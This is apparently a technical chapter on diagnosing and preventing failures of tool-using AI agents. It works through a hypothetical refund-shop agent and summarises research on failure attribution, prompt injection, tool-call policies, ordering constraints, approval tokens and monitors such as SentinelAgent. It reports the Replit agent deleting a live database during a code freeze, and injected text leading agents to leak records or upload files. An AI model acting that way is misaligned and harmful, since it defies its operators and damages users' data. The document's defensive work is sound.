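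The Replit incident had no attacker. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was trying out the agent, reported that it had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and said the company had started to separate development databases from production ones.

Tool misuse is the better label for the deletion. It looks at first like case D on the test, because either aiming the command at a development database or leaving it out would have saved the data. But the freeze was in force throughout, so the command was wrong whatever came before it, and a rule with no memory of earlier calls could have refused it. Masad's repair also works at the level of the single call, because it limits which data a call can reach. A supply-chain label doesn't fit, since nobody had tampered with a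 component.

That label could change with more facts, because Masad's statement doesn't list the calls that preceded the deletion. If Replit's agent was supposed to ask for confirmation before a destructive command and skipped that step, the incident would also be an orchestration failure.

### Finding the faulty step

The test assumes someone has found the call or step worth correcting. This takes a minute in a trace with five calls, but real traces can run to more than a hundred steps, and even experts struggle to find it in those.

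Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems working on general questions that often required web searches. Three experts spent about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, labelling the agent and step at fault. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. The researchers then had GPT-4o label the same failures in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake.

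Reading the whole log was the most accurate way to find the agent at fault, at 53.5%, while reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, but with only 14.2% accuracy. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step fell almost to zero for all three methods. Across runs of the one hand-built system in the data, however, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A team might therefore learn which agent to work on first, even if it can't trust the result for any single run.

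Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which earlier outputs each step used, then to trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. On the same 184 failures, this method with GLM-5.2 found the right agent 72.3% of the time and the exact step 52.7% of the time. The three original methods, also with GLM-5.2, found the step in 18% to 32% of cases, so most of the improvement came from the method rather than from a newer model.

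Naming the kind of failure is harder than finding the step where it happened. Deng and colleagues also used 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a larger collection. They found the exact step in up to 80.3% of these runs but named the right kind of failure in at most 41.0%.

The 80.3% may also overstate how well the method works. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the creators of Who&When Pro made its 12,326 failures. They took successful runs, inserted an error, and kept the runs that then failed. The faulty step is therefore known, but an inserted error may look different from one an agent makes naturally. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) lists telltale cues among the collection's limitations. In another collection that mixes inserted and natural errors, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones.

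Researchers also disagree about what counts as the faulty step. Suppose the refund agent asks for approval of $8,000, and a second agent that checks amounts approves it. Zhang and colleagues would blame the request, because it is the earliest error whose correction would save the run. Chen and colleagues would blame the approval, because the run could still have been saved until the checker missed the mistake. The shop could sensibly fix either step, but a team that counts failures by step will get different totals depending on which rule it uses.

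### Stages of an unsafe run

If the exact step is hard to find, an investigator might identify only the stage, such as planning or tool use. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) show why identifying one stage per incident is often not enough. They planted a harmful instruction in each of 328 office tasks, for example in a file, a web page or the agent's memory. They ran every task on 20 agent systems, pairing five models with four harnesses (the software that runs a model and manages its tools and permissions). Of the 6,560 runs, 68.0% were unsafe, and 97.4% of the unsafe runs still completed the user's task.

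For each unsafe run, software marked which of seven stages contained evidence of the problem. Planning and tool execution each had evidence in roughly 60% of these runs, and 97.7% of the runs had evidence at two or more stages.

These figures need caution, partly because the software based some of its marks on the design of the task instead of on the run. For example, it marked planning in every unsafe run whose task was designed to provoke unauthorised access. When Zhou and colleagues removed marks based only on the design, the share with evidence at several stages fell to 72.3%. No person has checked the marks against the runs, and Zhou and colleagues use them only as description. Evidence at a stage also doesn't mean that a repair there would have worked. Even so, if most unsafe runs involve several stages, people filling in an incident form with a single box for "stage" will have to choose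 arbitrarily.

### When the model chooses who acts

An orchestrator model that delegates work chooses a subagent by naming it as an argument in a call. This choice also determines which subagent carries out the work and which one checks it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) studies how the labels on subagents affect the choice.

In each of the 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator had four subagents. One had a risky goal, such as following a planted attack or ignoring danger, and the other three served the user. The orchestrator could change files only through a subagent. It saw a label for each subagent, which might give the subagent's model name, its tier, or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family. Some labels were false. The researchers tested 16 systems, built from eight orchestrator models and three harnesses, and kept 27,826 valid runs.

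The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. Reversing the labels had a smaller effect on the final action, which the risky response governed in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. In the examples Mao and colleagues print, the models behind the labels changed along with the labels, so the labels may not explain the whole increase.

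When another subagent's evidence contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still adopted that response or let the risky subagent act in 72.0% of cases on average (48% to 100% across systems). A language model judged the cases, and its judgments agreed reasonably well with those of experts on a sample of 96 runs (kappa of 0.72).

Delegation made the test harder to apply in one of their runs. A user asks for more disk space, and the orchestrator has a cache-cleaning script that actually deletes every cache directory. It gives the job to a subagent falsely labelled as belonging to its own model family. Another subagent checks the work, but only after the deletion. The answer to question 1 is yes, because a narrower clean-up command would have prevented the harm. The answer to question 2 is less clear. An earlier check would have helped only if the orchestrator had then stopped the deletion,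 and the 72.0% suggests that it might not have.

Earlier corrections did seem to work better. When the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and received contradicting evidence, the risk spread in 13.4% of the runs it corrected before the first action and in 56.5% of the runs it corrected afterwards. Mao and colleagues didn't assign the timing at random, so the early corrections may have come in easier cases.

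They also tried three defences with one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures, although the harm at the end of the run rose slightly under two of the three harnesses. Certifying the labels as genuine increased this final harm under all three, perhaps because the orchestrator trusted the labels more. Requiring a check before any change improved most measures under two harnesses but worsened most under the third, OpenClaw, where subagents' answers often failed to reach the orchestrator. Under OpenCode, the check also increased the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds.

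### What to log

Many disputes about labels come from missing records. Chen and colleagues found that a developer couldn't reliably identify the fault in at least 21% of the failures in Zhang and colleagues' collection of 184, because the logs included the agents' outputs but not their inputs. In Chen and colleagues' own collection of 220 failed runs, an automated investigator with complete records found the right component 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. With outputs alone, those rates were 54% and 17%.

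For the refund agent, the following records would settle most arguments:

- The full input to each model call, including instructions and tool results. In case D, this would show the hidden text and where it came from.
- The tool, arguments, credential and reply for each call, with the times of the request and the reply. In case B, this would show whether the model asked for approval and payment in the same response, before it could see a decision.
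- The idempotency key for each attempt at a payment, and a note of whether the engine or the model started the attempt. Without that note, nobody can tell whether case C calls for a new retry rule or a change to the model's instructions.
- The version of the procedure in force at the time, and the approvals as the approver's own system recorded them. Question 2 has no answer without an intended order.
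- For delegated work, the label the orchestrator saw, the model that was really behind it, and the subagent's own calls.

Some disputes need a rerun as well. The disk-space case depends on what the orchestrator would have done after an earlier warning, which logs of the original run can't show. An investigator could restart a copy of the system just before the disputed step, with test accounts in place of real ones, and change one thing. Since a model may answer differently each time, a single rerun proves little, and the investigator should report how often the change prevents the harm. Reruns by Chen and colleagues raised accuracy on the step only modestly, from 30.3% to 33.3%, but they mostly replayed single steps.

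Complete logs also create a risk because they hold customers' messages and records, the same data that the attacker wanted in case D. The shop should keep the logs where the refund agent can't read them.

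## Controls on individual tool calls

When an incident turns out to be tool misuse, as in case A, the shop needs to make that one wrong call impossible, or at least limit the damage it can do. This takes checks in program code that the model can't bypass, because instructing the model to use its permissions carefully is not enough. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) left four models to manage their own privileges and attacked them with planted instructions. On average, 90.6% of the attacks succeeded against agents that alternated between reasoning and acting, and 79.1% against agents that planned first.

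For Tool Misuse (T2), OWASP recommends checking access to a tool or validating each call before it runs, along with rate limits, clear operational boundaries and logs. Most of the preventive steps in its more detailed playbook on tool execution can apply to one call at a time.

### Giving each call less power

The playbook starts by limiting which tools an agent can run. The shop can also reduce the inputs each tool takes. If a payment tool takes an order number, an amount and a recipient, the model can get any of the three wrong. The shop can replace it with a tool that takes only the order number, which the model can still get wrong, and looks up the price and the buyer. Case A can't happen with this tool because the model never supplies an amount. But the shop loses partial refunds unless it adds another tool for them with its own check.

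Credentials can be narrower too. OWASP recommends just-in-time access, which means granting a permission only when a task requires it and revoking it immediately afterwards. If the payment service supports this, the shop could replace its standing $10,000 key with one limited to $80 that expires in five minutes. The payment service would then reject an $8,000 payment even if the shop's own checks were broken.

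*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) keeps credentials off the agent's machine. A gateway on a separate host checks each call and supplies the credential only after allowing it, so an attacker who takes over the agent finds no credentials to steal. This protects only the calls that go through the gateway. In tests with two agent runtimes that still had their own shell, file and web tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

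An argument schema can restrict values as well as types, for example by setting a maximum refund of $200. But the same maximum applies to every order, so it would block a full refund on a $2,000 sofa and still let the agent refund $200 on an $80 order.

Rate limits cap the damage from a fault that nobody has noticed yet. With a limit of twenty refunds an hour, an agent could lose the shop up to $200,000 an hour using the $10,000 credential, but only $4,000 using a $200 credential. A rate limit has to count earlier calls, so under the definitions used here it is a workflow-level control, although OWASP lists it among the controls on tools.

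A sandbox runs a tool in an isolated container. OWASP's version blocks access to sensitive resources and the wider network, limits processor time and memory, and resets or destroys the container after each use. This works well for tools that run code or convert files. It helps much less with a legitimate payment tool, because the tool must reach the payment service to work and destroying the container doesn't reverse a payment.

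### A policy for the refund tool

For a refund, the right limit is the price of the order. The policy could be:

allow pay(*order*, *amount*, *recipient*) only if 0 < *amount* ≤ price(*order*) and *recipient* = buyer(*order*)

Here price and buyer are look-ups in the shop's order database. The checking code has to do these look-ups itself, because a model that has misread the price would otherwise pass the same wrong price to the check. The code should also confirm that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation. Otherwise, the agent could refund a different customer for their sofa and still satisfy both conditions.

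| Case | Payment call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | $8,000 to the buyer of an $80 order | Refused |
| B | $80 to the buyer, before approval | Allowed |
| C | $80 to the buyer, twice | Both allowed |
| D | None | The policy never applies |

Cases B and C pass because the policy has no memory of earlier calls.

Case D needs the email rule from earlier, which lets the agent write only to the address on the order. That rule stops the leak, but only after the model has followed the hidden instructions and read other customers' records. The instructions and the records remain in its context, so it might try another tool, or put the records in a permitted email to the buyer, who may be the attacker. A further rule that limits the look-up tool to the current customer's records would stop the wrong plan earlier.

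The shop also has to decide what happens after the code refuses a call. If the code returns an error and lets the model continue, an honest customer may still get her refund, but an attacker gets another try. If the code ends the run, a small mistake by the model can keep the customer from getting her refund. It would make sense to return an error when the refund amount is wrong and end the run when the model tries to email a stranger.

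### Policies that a model writes

Two rules are easy to write by hand, but a general assistant may need different limits for every task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the policy for each task and ordinary code to enforce it.

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum value or a text pattern. It also specifies what follows a refusal, which can be an error message, a question to the user or the end of the run. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and the code blocks any call that no rule allows. The refund policy would look roughly like this:

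allow pay when *amount* ≤ 80 and *recipient* = "buyer 4417", otherwise return an error

The conditions can't query the order database, so the 80 and the buyer's number have to be written into the policy for each refund. In Progent, a model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. For instance, the model could lower the payment limit to $80 after the look-up.

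Those changes are risky because the model bases them partly on tool results, which an attacker may have written. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. Before a new policy *P*′ takes effect, a solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, tests whether

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

If the new policy permits nothing that the old one refused, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

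With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another prompt injection benchmark, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, keeping the first policy unchanged brought attack success down to 2.5%, and human review brought it to 0%. Progent reduced task completion slightly, from 79.4% to 76.3% in an earlier version of the paper, as quoted by Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) in *NOMOS*.

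AgentDojo's tool filter is a much simpler defence. A model picks the tools for a task before the run starts, without considering their arguments. Shi and colleagues found that the filter stopped fewer attacks than Progent and that the agent completed fewer tasks with it. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports better results for the filter. On 76 tasks from AgentDojo's published runs, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time with the filter, and the agent completed 69.7% of tasks, compared with 67.1% without any defence. A filter works when the attack needs a tool that the task doesn't, so it would not stop case A, where the bad refund uses the same tool as a good one.

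Progent also assumes that the user is honest and that the attacker controls only what the tools return. In the refund shop, the customer writes the request and may be the attacker. If she asks for an $8,000 refund, the model might write a policy that allows it. The shop should therefore put its limits in a fixed policy, which Progent applies before the model's rules, and have its own code fill in the price and the buyer.

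### Rules from a written policy

Yu and colleagues start from an organisation's written policy instead of the user's request. A model translates each clause into candidate rules, choosing conditions from a fixed list. It does this five times, and the system keeps the rules that most attempts agree on. Ordinary code then checks that each rule can work with the available tools. Once the agent is running, no model is involved in applying the rules. They rely only on facts from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that the user has approved something has no effect.

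They compared NOMOS with Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the same open-weight Gemma model for both.

| Set-up | Attack success | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent, with model-written policies | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

There were only 16 user tasks, so the gap between 62.5% and 70.8% could be due to chance. Progent did worse here than in its own tests, perhaps because a smaller model wrote its policies.

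All the attacks that got past Progent came in tasks where the user hadn't named the recipient's account. Four of them were refund tasks, in which the user asked the agent to send someone "the difference". A policy based on that request has no account number to check against, so the attacker's account passes. NOMOS allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in past transactions, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent still sent the attacker's payment to somebody else in the account's history. The refund policy above is stricter because it accepts only the buyer of that order.

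Yu and colleagues work for the company behind NOMOS. They wrote the banking policy themselves and revised it once after seeing that it blocked legitimate tasks. Their results on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, are more convincing because the benchmark comes with its own policies. Among calls that changed something, such as a booking or an order, the share that broke the encoded rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks.

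Much of that improvement came from checking the sequence of steps. NOMOS records each confirmation from the user and accepts it only once. Missing confirmations accounted for 61% of the calls it blocked for the airline and 84% for the retailer. An agent that changes a booking before the customer agrees to the change makes the same kind of mistake as in case B.

### When the tool itself is malicious

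All of these checks assume that a tool works as described. Tool misuse is a wrong call to a working tool, but a malicious tool can do harm even when the call is correct. Suppose the shop installs a refund tool from a public directory. The agent uses it to refund a buyer $80, the policy allows the call, and the buyer gets her money. The tool also sends the shop's stored passwords to a stranger. No check on the arguments can catch this, because the amount and the recipient are both correct.

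*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) groups the harms a malicious tool can cause under the three traditional headings of computer security. The tool can steal data or credentials (confidentiality), corrupt or delete what the agent relies on (integrity), or slow down or lock the system (availability). It often has the same access to files as the agent, so it can do damage unrelated to the arguments it receives.

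Hu and colleagues used coding models to produce thousands of malicious tools and tested existing scanners on them. A widely used malware service missed almost all of them. Rejecting a tool if any of six scanners flagged it caught most of the malicious tools, but it also caught more than half of the harmless code repositories in every category. An organization using this rule would have to reject or investigate most of the harmless tools it wanted to install. The malicious tools were synthetic, so detection rates for real ones may differ.

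The shop therefore needs provenance checks, which establish where a tool came from and whether anyone has changed it. OWASP recommends digital signatures on tool definitions, an inventory of each agent's software components, and restrictions on installing untrusted tools. A signature shows who published the code and that it hasn't changed since, but not whether the publisher is honest. Kodathala cites an email package, postmark-mcp, that had 15 clean releases before a later one added code to leak email. A valid signature on that release would not have revealed the leak. A shop that stayed on a reviewed version and inspected each update before installing it would have had a chance to notice the added code.

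Sandboxes are more useful here than they were against a wrong refund. If the sandbox lets the tool reach the payment service but not the shop's files or the rest of the internet, the tool can steal little data and send it to few places.

### Blocked refunds and outdated rules

The refund policy will sometimes block a proper refund. If the shop also owes the customer $6 for return postage, the correct payment is $86, which is more than the order's price. If the order was a gift, the shop may want to refund someone other than the buyer. Each exception needs another rule or a person to handle it.

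A badly chosen rule can block far more than this. In a small test on banking tasks, Kodathala's gateway stopped all seven calls that would have benefited the attacker, but its list of known payees also stopped a legitimate first payment to someone new. A shop with such a list would refuse the first refund to every new customer. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies on AgentDojo with the same enforcement software. Under a policy based partly on where a call's arguments came from, the agent completed 62.5% of tasks when there were no attacks. Under a stricter policy that blocked any consequential call once the agent had read untrusted content, it completed 33.2%. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded under either policy, so the stricter one reduced completed tasks by nearly half with almost no gain in security.

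The policy can matter more than the system that enforces it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared its own system with Progent, using hand-written policies for Progent, and no attack succeeded against either. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people easily make mistakes in hand-written policies.

Models also make mistakes when writing these rules. In Yu and colleagues' tests, 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer were defective. One rule blocked every tool, including the login tools, until the user had logged in. Another, from a trial with a telephone company's policy, would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. Yu and colleagues caught this one by replaying recorded runs against the rules before using them. A shop could do the same whenever it changes its refund policy.

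Replays like this find rules that block too much, but they don't reveal missing rules. The retailer's policy limited where refunds could go, but no compiled rule enforced that limit, so some refunds went to the wrong place.

### Asking a person first

OWASP recommends explicit user approval for calls with financial, medical or administrative effects. For a refund, the approver should be a member of staff, because a customer might approve an $8,000 refund. To catch case A, the approver has to see the amount, the recipient and the price of the order together. The code must then run exactly the call the approver saw and approved, or the model could change the amount afterwards.

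Reviewing each of 1,000 daily refunds for 30 seconds takes more than eight hours. People who approve hundreds of correct refunds in a row are likely to stop reading them, and attackers can exploit this, as Microsoft's testers did. OWASP suggests automating low-risk approvals, limiting the number of requests and spreading them among reviewers.

If the shop reviews only refunds above $200, and those are 3% of the total, review time drops to 15 minutes a day. An attacker who learns the threshold can ask for $199, so the price check still has to run on every refund that no person reviews.

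## Controls on the order of steps

In case B, the amount was right but the payment came too early, so the shop has to control which step can come next. A cap on payments would not help. Bryan and colleagues recommend safeguards that control the flow of an agent system deterministically, meaning that program code enforces the order whatever the model writes. These safeguards can ensure that security checks and key agents take part in a run, or limit the tools and data available in certain circumstances.

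Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the order of steps reduces an agent's autonomy, which is much of what makes it useful. They say the right balance depends on the system. The refund is easy to constrain because its five steps are the same every time, and the shop gains nothing from letting the model choose to pay before approval. An agent that investigates why a supplier's deliveries are late is much harder to constrain, because nobody can say in advance which records it will need.

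In its 2026 update, Microsoft applies the same advice to human approval. Its testers had bypassed systems that ask for approval only some of the time, so it recommends triggering approval requests deterministically. It also tells developers to split compound actions before asking for approval, and to base each request on the underlying tool calls, not the agent's description. For example, the approver should read "pay $80 to the buyer of this order" rather than a model's summary such as "routine refund, all checks passed".

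### Rules about what must come first

Software security has an older version of this idea, called control-flow integrity. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) describes it as restricting a program to valid paths so that an attacker can't hijack it. An ordinary program's code shows most of its valid paths, but a model that picks its own steps has no such code, so someone has to write down the permitted order.

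Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has developers write it as rules about earlier and later calls. One of its rules for a shop requires the agent to identify the customer before it opens an order, and requires the order to belong to that customer. A refund rule of the same kind would be:

*c*ₜ = pay(*o*) ⇒ there is a *t*′ < *t* with *c*ₜ′ = approve(*o*) and *r*ₜ′ = "approved"

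Here *c*ₜ is the call at time *t*, *r*ₜ is its result and *o* is the order. Agent-C applies the rules while the model is still producing a call:

1. It reads the model's output so far as a proposed tool call.
2. It looks up any facts that the rules need, such as who placed the order.
3. A solver tests whether adding the call to the trace would break a rule.
4. If it would, Agent-C has the model generate again, with a penalty on the rejected version.
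5. If the model keeps failing, Agent-C records an error and runs nothing.

With open-weight models, Agent-C can correct a single argument or tool name this way. Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose all the probabilities Agent-C needs, so it has those models generate a whole new call instead.

The refund rule stops case B. It doesn't stop two payments after one approval, because the approval comes before both payments. A rule in Agent-C's language can also forbid a payment that follows another payment for the same order. But in case C the workflow engine repeats the payment, and Agent-C checks only the calls that the model generates, so it wouldn't check the second $80 payment.

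The researchers tested Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and on 34 tasks of their own in which the user asks for something the policy forbids. The figures in the table are percentages of τ-bench tasks.

| Model | Followed the policy, alone | Followed the policy, with Agent-C | Completed within policy, alone | Completed within policy, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4 | 100 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
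| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 100 | 66.1 | 70.6 |

The 100% is almost guaranteed, since Agent-C refuses any call that breaks the rules and the researchers had encoded the policies as those rules. The completion figures are more informative. They count a task only if the agent also followed the policy, which explains some of the gain, but they show that enforcing the order of steps needn't reduce the number of tasks completed. On the retail tasks, Agent-C raised completion for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B from 25.5% to 53.3%, while DynaGuard, which has a second model judge the agent's behaviour, lowered it to 9.6%. On the forbidden requests, no agent under Agent-C carried out the harmful action.

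The researchers added a tool whose only effect is to record a customer's consent in the trace. This is useful because Kekatos and colleagues found almost no such records in the attack benchmarks they examined. But the agent calls the tool itself, so a model that misreads a customer could record consent she never gave.

### Refusing to let the agent stop

Rules about which steps must come first don't require an agent to take any step, so an agent that looks up a customer's order and then stops has broken none of them. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adds duties that the agent must fulfil before it can finish.

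Their system starts from a written manual of the kind companies give to staff. One model translates the manual into formal rules, another writes test traces and labels them as compliant or not, and a third settles the remaining disagreements. The rules use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order. Two rules for the refund would be:

¬pay(*o*) W approved(*o*)

F notified(*o*)

W means "weak until", so the first rule forbids payment until approval, and forbids it throughout if approval never comes. F means "eventually", so the second rule requires a notification before the run ends. Each rule applies to one order at a time, so approving one customer's lamp doesn't permit a payment for another customer's sofa.

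Software then compiles the rules into a graph. Each point in the graph represents the requirements that the rest of the run must still meet. Because tool results are not known in advance, the software models the run as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines results. At each point, the software marks unsafe calls, which break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. It also marks calls that bring an unmet requirement closer to completion.

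During a run, MENTOR blocks unsafe calls and gives the agent the missing step, for example "First: check the distance" before a travel booking. It also treats ending the run as a call, which it blocks until the agent has met any open duty or reached a preset limit on the number of calls. If the framework had to run a check like MENTOR's on the seller's stop word, the agent would be reminded that the customer is still waiting. The check can't guarantee that the customer is paid, since the agent could use up its calls without paying her.

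Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as passed only if all five runs succeeded. The table gives the percentages for two commercial models.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Haiku 4.5 alone | Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (47) | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (43) | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
| Retail (57) | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
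| Airline (44) | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

The standard errors are 5 to 8 points because there are so few tasks, so the change for Haiku 4.5 on retail could be chance. Weaker models tended to gain more on a second benchmark. On its banking tasks, Llama 3.1 rose from 0% to 76%, while Qwen3.6 rose from 82% to 90%.

The advice seems to matter as much as the blocking. With Gemma 4 on the Operations tasks, the agent succeeded in 51% of cases alone, 47% with Progent, 28% with DynaGuard and 72% with MENTOR. Anand and colleagues found that agents under the other guards often kept repeating a blocked call. AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written rules, did better than Progent and DynaGuard at 62%, but here its rules came from MENTOR's own translation process.

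The running costs are low. Anand and colleagues did the translation once per manual with Claude Opus 5 on a $100 monthly subscription, and the added delay was negligible. At runtime, a small extra model called the labeller turns the task and any free-text tool results into facts that the rules can use. Its most expensive version cost at most 1.2 cents per test case on the main benchmark.

The labeller is also a weak point because it reads text that an outsider may have written. These tests didn't cover that risk, since they measured compliance on ordinary tasks and included no attacker. A short list of allowed labels limits what such text can achieve, but the text could still lead the labeller to choose "approved" wrongly if that label is on the list. MENTOR also doesn't check what the agent tells people, and Anand and colleagues don't consider it suitable for work that involves conversation,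 so a refund agent that talks to customers would need additional controls.

### A plan the attacker can't edit

Under a graph of permitted steps, the model still chooses among those steps after it has read the attacker's text. A stricter design settles the steps beforehand. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes such "plan-then-execute" agents, which work as follows:

1. A trusted planner reads the user's request and lists the tool calls and outputs that the task requires.
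2. The system fixes that plan before anything reads untrusted content.
3. A model reads the emails, web pages or records and supplies what the planned calls need. A sanitiser may first strip out text that looks like instructions.
4. A monitor allows the planned calls and blocks any others.

CaMeL, one design in this family, keeps untrusted content away from the component that plans. It writes plans in a restricted form of Python, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), and labels data by its origin and checks the labels when a call runs. The labels address attacks that a fixed plan alone doesn't prevent, since an attacker may try to get secrets into an email that the plan already includes. For example, a check on origin could let an order notification include details of the customer's own order but refuse anything from other customers' records.

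A fixed refund plan contains neither the bulk read of records nor the email to a stranger in case D, so the monitor refuses both even if the model attempts them. As with Progent's policies, the shop must allow for the customer being the attacker, so it should write the plan from its own refund procedure and treat her message as data. This plan is the same for every refund, so an ordinary workflow engine can run it without a planner model. Planner models are more useful for a personal assistant, whose tasks differ every day and whose user is usually not the attacker.

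The form of the plan matters. *PlanGuard* (2026) has an isolated planner that receives only the user's instruction and the tool definitions, and returns a reference set of actions. When the agent attempts a call, the system compares it with the set and passes an exact match. The set for a refund would be

{look up, check, approve, pay, notify}

PlanGuard checks each call against a fixed reference set without considering earlier calls. This check can catch the added steps in case D, but not the early payment in case B or the repeated payment in case C.

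A plan can put steps in the wrong order, and a security test may not reveal the mistake. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* judges an agent by comparing it with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted content. This isolates the harm that an attacker's text causes. If the plan puts payment before approval, both agents pay early, so the comparison shows no difference.

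### Watching the whole run

When a model delegates work in a multi-agent system, there may be no fixed order of steps to enforce. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) monitors such systems by representing each run as a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and their messages and calls as edges. Before deployment, it uses the system's configuration to build a static graph of every permitted interaction. A language model then predicts normal and dangerous paths, which security experts correct and extend.

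While the agents work, one module collects events and adds them to a graph of the current run. A second module checks individual nodes and edges for problems, using rules to check permissions and language models to detect suspicious content. It also compares the path so far with a library of attack paths. If a path looks suspicious, the module repeats its checks on that path at a stricter setting, and if it still finds nothing wrong, it refers the path to a person. A third module sends alerts and recommends repairs.

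He et al. first tested SentinelAgent on an email assistant with three agents, which classify, summarise and answer messages. In one attack, an email with a link to a malicious website posed as a notice from the personnel department and asked the assistant to forward it to someone else. The classifying agent marked the email as low priority and needing an automatic reply, and the answering agent forwarded it. He et al. report that SentinelAgent detected this attack and another that extracted the user's schedule.

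The useful signs of these attacks were in the content, such as a recipient with no part in the conversation, rather than in the order of steps. He et al. acknowledge that both attacks followed paths the assistant also uses for harmless mail, since some ordinary messages go straight from the classifier to the responder. Yet they also list that transition among the signs of attack. A monitor that treated it as an attack would raise an alarm on ordinary automatic replies.

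Their other example was Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose system of agents. A local file contained text claiming that access was denied and that the only way to read the file was to run it as a program. The agent that runs code did not run it at first because the script would connect to a remote server. The orchestrator asked the user to confirm, the user typed "yes", and the script uploaded a settings file from the user's machine. The user approved the action before it happened, as a rule about order would require, but the orchestrator's question mentioned only a server and credentials, not the file that would be uploaded. Microsoft's advice to build approval requests from the underlying calls addresses this failure.

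He and colleagues offer these case studies as evidence but report no measured detection rate, so it is unclear how often SentinelAgent would miss an attack or raise a false alarm. They accept that its language models can make mistakes or be manipulated by hostile text, and that analysing long runs may be expensive. They also assume that nobody has compromised SentinelAgent itself. Because it collects traces in near real time, an alert may arrive after a payment has gone through, when it can help only with the investigation. A graph monitor suits systems whose paths nobody can list beforehand, but the shop would still want a control that can refuse a payment before it is made.

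### An approval the agent can't write

Businesses dealt with premature and fraudulent payments long before they had AI agents. In 1987, the computer scientists David Clark and David Wilson set out a security model based on commercial practice. Central to it is *separation of duty*, in which a company gives different parts of a transaction to different people. For instance, the employee who orders goods does not confirm their arrival or authorise the payment, so fraud requires at least two people to cooperate.

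For refunds, the shop can apply this with an approval token, a fuller version of the signed approval number described earlier:

1. The agent asks for approval and gives the order number.
2. A member of staff, or a separate program with its own credential, makes the decision.
3. The approver's system issues a signed token that names the order and has an expiry time.
4. The payment tool verifies the signature, the order number and the expiry time before it pays.

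In case B the agent has no token yet, so the payment fails. The agent's credential must not allow it to issue tokens, or it could approve its own refunds. The same risk applies to the tool that records a confirmation in Agent-C's tests. If the customer confirmed by pressing a button on the shop's website, a mistake by the model couldn't create a confirmation.

A second agent is a weaker approver than it may appear. If both agents use the same model and read the same customer message, text that fools one may well fool the other. Clark and Wilson's reasoning depends on the two parties being unlikely to go wrong together. A small program that checks the order's status in the database and never reads the message would be more independent than a second agent.

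### One key for each refund

The token alone doesn't stop case C, since the engine can present it twice, but an idempotency key can stop it. An operation is *idempotent* if doing it again has no further effect, like pressing a lift button that is already lit. Payments aren't naturally idempotent, so the payment service has to keep a record of the keys it has already used.

The engine creates a key when the refund is approved, stores it before the first attempt to pay, and sends it with every attempt. When a request arrives, the service looks for the key in its records. If the key is new, the service stores it and makes the payment as a single operation, so two simultaneous requests can't both trigger a payment. If the key is already there, the service returns the earlier result without paying again. In case C, the first request pays $80 and the reply is lost. The second request gets the missing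 reply, and the customer receives the $80 only once.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing the key. The order number is too broad, since a customer who returns one lamp in March and another from the same order in April is owed two refunds. The approval number is about right because it ties each approval to one payment. Program code should supply the key, because one model in the RetryBench tests often chose a plausible but wrong one.

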